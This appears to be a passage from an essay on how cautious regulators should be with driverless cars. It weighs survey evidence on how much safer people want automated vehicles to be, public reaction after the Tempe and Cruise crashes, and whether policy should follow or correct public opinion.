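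The 30 people saved also have claims, since they never consented to the risk from human drivers. A regulator that bans the fleet stops a company that would have saved them, which goes beyond failing to save them itself. Goodall cites an argument by Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard that automated vehicles should become mandatory once they are safer than average for other road users. A mandate is impractical while the cars run in only a few cities, but it follows quite naturally from the premise about consent. If people shouldn't impose avoidable danger on strangers, then human drivers will also have to justify driving once a safer alternative is widely available.

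### The strategic argument

Someone who counts all deaths equally can still favour caution, on four premises:

- People demand more safety from machines than from human drivers.
- A shocking crash would turn many people against driverless cars.
- Their hostility would slow adoption.
- Caution makes such a crash less likely, and costs fewer lives than the setback would.

Surveys provide good evidence that people demand more of machines, but that doesn't mean crashes slow adoption. To know whether they do, we have to look at what passengers, companies and governments did after crashes.

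### How much safer people want the cars to be

The best-known estimate comes from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), which surveyed 499 people in Tianjin, China. Each person rated how acceptable various levels of risk would be for either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. For the same share of people to accept the risk of death, self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. The average ratio there was 5.5 for deaths and 4.0 for injuries, compared with 4.7 and 2.4 in China.

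Taken literally, the answers imply that human driving is also too dangerous. Half of the South Koreans would accept human driving only if its death rate were about an eighth of the real one, yet South Koreans still drive. Goodall points out that the Chinese respondents had also read figures for American crashes that were only about a quarter of the true ones. This may have made them stricter. The ratio is more believable than the absolute numbers, because people in both groups read the same background figures.

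Waymo's cars have five to six times fewer injury crashes than the company's human benchmark, so they would meet the average ratio for injuries in both countries. Nobody knows yet whether they would meet the ratio for deaths.

Liu, Wang and Vincent also studied why people are stricter with machines. They asked 292 Chinese university students to imagine riding in a taxi driven either by a human or by a computer, and told them it was as safe as human drivers are on average. The students found the risk less acceptable with the self-driving car. Lower trust in how it would drive explained the difference, while greater fear did not.

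Americans also demand a high level of safety from self-driving cars. In the first of three studies in *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021), 873 people said how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in one, and another 872 answered the same question about a human ride-hailing driver. Only 11 per cent of the first group would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver, the lowest safety threshold in RAND's comparison.

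Both groups rated their own driving very highly. The median respondent believed that 66 per cent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. A majority could in principle be right, because nine drivers in ten could have a third of the average crash rate if the remaining tenth had seven times the average. But in the second study, half of the 896 respondents claimed to be safer than at least 76 per cent of drivers, and at most 24 per cent of drivers can be that safe.

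Shariff and colleagues call this illusory superiority, the common tendency to think oneself better than average. One likely reason for it is that drivers get very little feedback on how safely they drive. At the human crash rate in Waymo's cities, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year has an injury crash about once in 27 years, so a fairly dangerous driver can go a decade or more without learning that they are dangerous.

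People who rated themselves more highly also demanded more of self-driving cars, so Shariff and colleagues tested, with 1,925 participants, whether telling people about the tendency to overrate oneself would make them less demanding. The explanation lowered participants' ratings of themselves from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also lowered the standard they set for human taxi drivers, but had no clear effect on the standard for automated ones. Overconfidence therefore probably isn't the main reason people are stricter with machines.

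All these answers concern hypothetical cars. Several polls from 2026 cover opinions about the cars now on the road, including Pew Research Center's, reported in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026), and YouGov's May survey. The University of Southern California's LABarometer survey covers Los Angeles County, and Mass Transit reported the results of a *San Francisco Chronicle* poll of San Francisco voters.

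| Poll | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | 5,119 US adults | How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car? | 71% not too or not at all; 7% extremely or very |
| YouGov | 1,112 US citizens | Which is safer to ride in now? | 65% a car with an average human driver; 7% a driverless car |
| LABarometer | 1,280 Los Angeles County residents | How safe from accidents are driverless taxis? | 9% safe or very safe, against 12% for Uber and Lyft |
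| Mass Transit | 1,077 San Francisco voters | Are self-driving cars a good thing? | 42% good; 18% negative; 39% mixed |

The gap between 9 and 12 per cent in Los Angeles is small enough to be due to chance. Residents there also felt safer from harassment or crime in driverless taxis than in Uber and Lyft cars, and women accounted for most of that difference.

Some of the beliefs in these polls look wrong, at least about Waymo. In YouGov's survey, 61 per cent thought a pedestrian at a crosswalk was safer with an average human driver, and 11 per cent chose a driverless car. Waymo reports more than 90 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had. But YouGov asked about driverless cars in general, and some operators publish too little for anyone to tell whether people are wrong about them.

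Few Americans have ridden in a driverless car. Pew found that 5 per cent of its respondents had, while Batur and Pendyala, using a larger survey from February and March, put the share at about one in 14. Among Pew respondents who had ridden in one, 40 per cent would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. Riding probably reassures people, but those who were already comfortable were also more likely to try it.

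### What happened after crashes

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first known case of an automated vehicle killing a pedestrian. Before the crash, the American Automobile Association had found that the share of US drivers afraid to ride in a driverless vehicle fell from 78 per cent in early 2017 to 63 per cent that December. By April 2018 it had risen to 73 per cent, according to Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*. Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018) reported that opinion of the cars' safety had worsened by a net 20 percentage points since January.

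Much of the change may have been brief. *Automated Vehicle Failure* (Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of 1,409 Americans that happened to be running from two weeks before the crash until the end of April. Trust and acceptance fell after the crash but returned to their earlier levels in about a month. People's sense of how safe the vehicles were had not recovered when the survey ended.

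In September 2023, shortly before the Cruise crash, 44 per cent of San Francisco voters supported driverless passenger service in the city, and by July 2025 67 per cent did, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025). GrowSF is an advocacy group that favours the cars, but it asked about both support and opposition in neutral words, and a 23-point rise is hard to attribute to chance. Support for the cars that remained evidently grew despite the crash and Cruise's closure.

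National attitudes haven't followed San Francisco's. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that comfort with fully automated robotaxis declined over those years, while comfort with automated trains and subways rose. Most of the drivers surveyed had probably seen robotaxis in the news far more often than in person.

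People's opinion of a company can also differ from their willingness to use its service. During 2026, the public's impression of Waymo worsened, but more people said they would consider using it, according to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026).

Waymo's California rides dipped in the summer of 2026, after the publicity about work zones, but there is no sign that passengers left in large numbers. Rides reached a record in September as freeway access returned, so slower routes may explain the dip better than fear does. Fear may still have had a small effect, because ridership might otherwise have grown faster.

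Passengers are a small and unusually willing group, though. Most people who dislike the cars already don't ride in them, so they can't slow adoption by staying away, but they can vote for politicians who promise to keep the cars out. The strategic argument therefore depends more on how governments and investors respond to a crash than on how passengers do.

So far, crashes have mostly hurt the company responsible. Uber halted its tests after the Tempe crash and sold its self-driving division in 2020, but Waymo opened a paid taxi service in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, in December 2018, with safety drivers aboard. After a Cruise crash in San Francisco, regulators suspended the company and General Motors later stopped funding it, while Waymo kept growing in the city.

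None of these crashes killed many people at once. A fleet-wide failure that killed 50 people in an afternoon might have a very different effect, and the nearest evidence comes from other technologies. Germany shut eight nuclear reactors within months of the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2019) estimates that the phase-out led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution from coal plants. A disaster in another country can therefore make a government give up something that saves lives, although the parallel is imperfect because Germany had planned to leave nuclear power before the accident.

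### Whether caution prevents a backlash

The risk of a public backlash justifies a lasting delay in adoption only if the backlash would be both likely and long. Bringing mass adoption forward by a year is worthwhile unless it adds more than a 10 per cent chance of a ten-year setback. Cautious rules would also have to prevent the disaster that triggers the backlash, because postponing it by a year gains very little.

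A stricter threshold can't prevent all fatal crashes. If a fleet drives a billion miles a year and its cars are five times as safe as human drivers, they will be involved in an average of 2.2 deaths a year, and the chance of at least one is 89 per cent. If they are ten times as safe, the chance is still 67 per cent. Some of those deaths will be another driver's fault, but a large fleet will sooner or later cause one through its own error. If any such death is enough to turn the public against the technology, no realistic threshold can prevent that reaction.

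The strategic argument is more convincing if the public reacts to the kind of failure and to how the company behaves afterwards. Shariff and colleagues describe research on "betrayal aversion", a strong dislike of harm caused by something meant to protect people. In one experiment, people awarded larger punitive damages when a smoke alarm caused a fire than when a refrigerator did. In another, people preferred a vaccine with a 2 per cent chance of not working to one with a 1 per cent chance of not working and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm.

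If people feel the same way about cars, a company that promises to end road deaths makes its first fatal mistake more damaging. Reimer gave companies similar advice in Sataua's article: "Under-promising and over-delivering always wins."

Several cautious measures would reduce the chance of a backlash without much delay. A cap on the number of cars in each city limits how many can fail together. Promptly fixing repeated errors makes the next crash less likely to look like one the company should have prevented. Full disclosure also helps, because hiding the facts of a crash can turn it into a scandal. Fear of a backlash is a weaker reason to hold back all the cars until they are nearly perfect, because the cars would still crash sometimes, and the public would have been told to expect no crashes.

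### Follow public opinion or correct it

If a regulator follows the surveys and requires driverless cars to be 4.5 times as safe as human drivers, a car that is only three times as safe stays off the road. About seven more people then die for every billion miles that humans drive in its place. Allowing the car, however, exposes people to a risk that many of them say they would refuse.

One reason to follow the public's views on acceptable risk is that they aren't all mistakes. Liu, Wang and Vincent note from earlier research that people find a risk less acceptable when it is new, hard to control or potentially catastrophic. All three apply to a fleet whose cars share the same software. The usual comparison of average death rates leaves these features out, so the public may be responding to a real danger that it misses.

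However, what people tell pollsters often conflicts with what they do. The South Koreans who would accept only an eighth of today's road deaths still drive, presumably because cars are too useful to give up. A regulator that held every vehicle to the standard people state would have to start by taking human drivers off the road.

The regulator can separate questions of value from questions of fact. Questions of value include how much worse it is to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, and whether one district may bear more risk so that others bear less. The public has as good a claim as any engineer to settle these, preferably through elected officials. Whether a Waymo is more likely than a human driver to hit someone at a crosswalk is a question of fact, and 61 per cent of people can be wrong about it. On questions of fact, the regulator should publish the evidence and act on it, even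 if the public takes years to accept it.

The public's demands are also less extreme than the multiples suggest. In YouGov's survey, 71 per cent wanted more regulation of driverless cars. In a June poll reported by Ardary (2026) in *Poll*, Texans supported the vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. Regulators could meet much of that demand with independent audits and strict liability, neither of which requires a car to be four or five times as safe as a human driver.

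Where the regulator defers to people's fears, it should give more weight to pedestrians' fears than to passengers'. A passenger who is afraid of driverless taxis can call one with a driver, but a pedestrian can't choose which vehicles to cross in front of.
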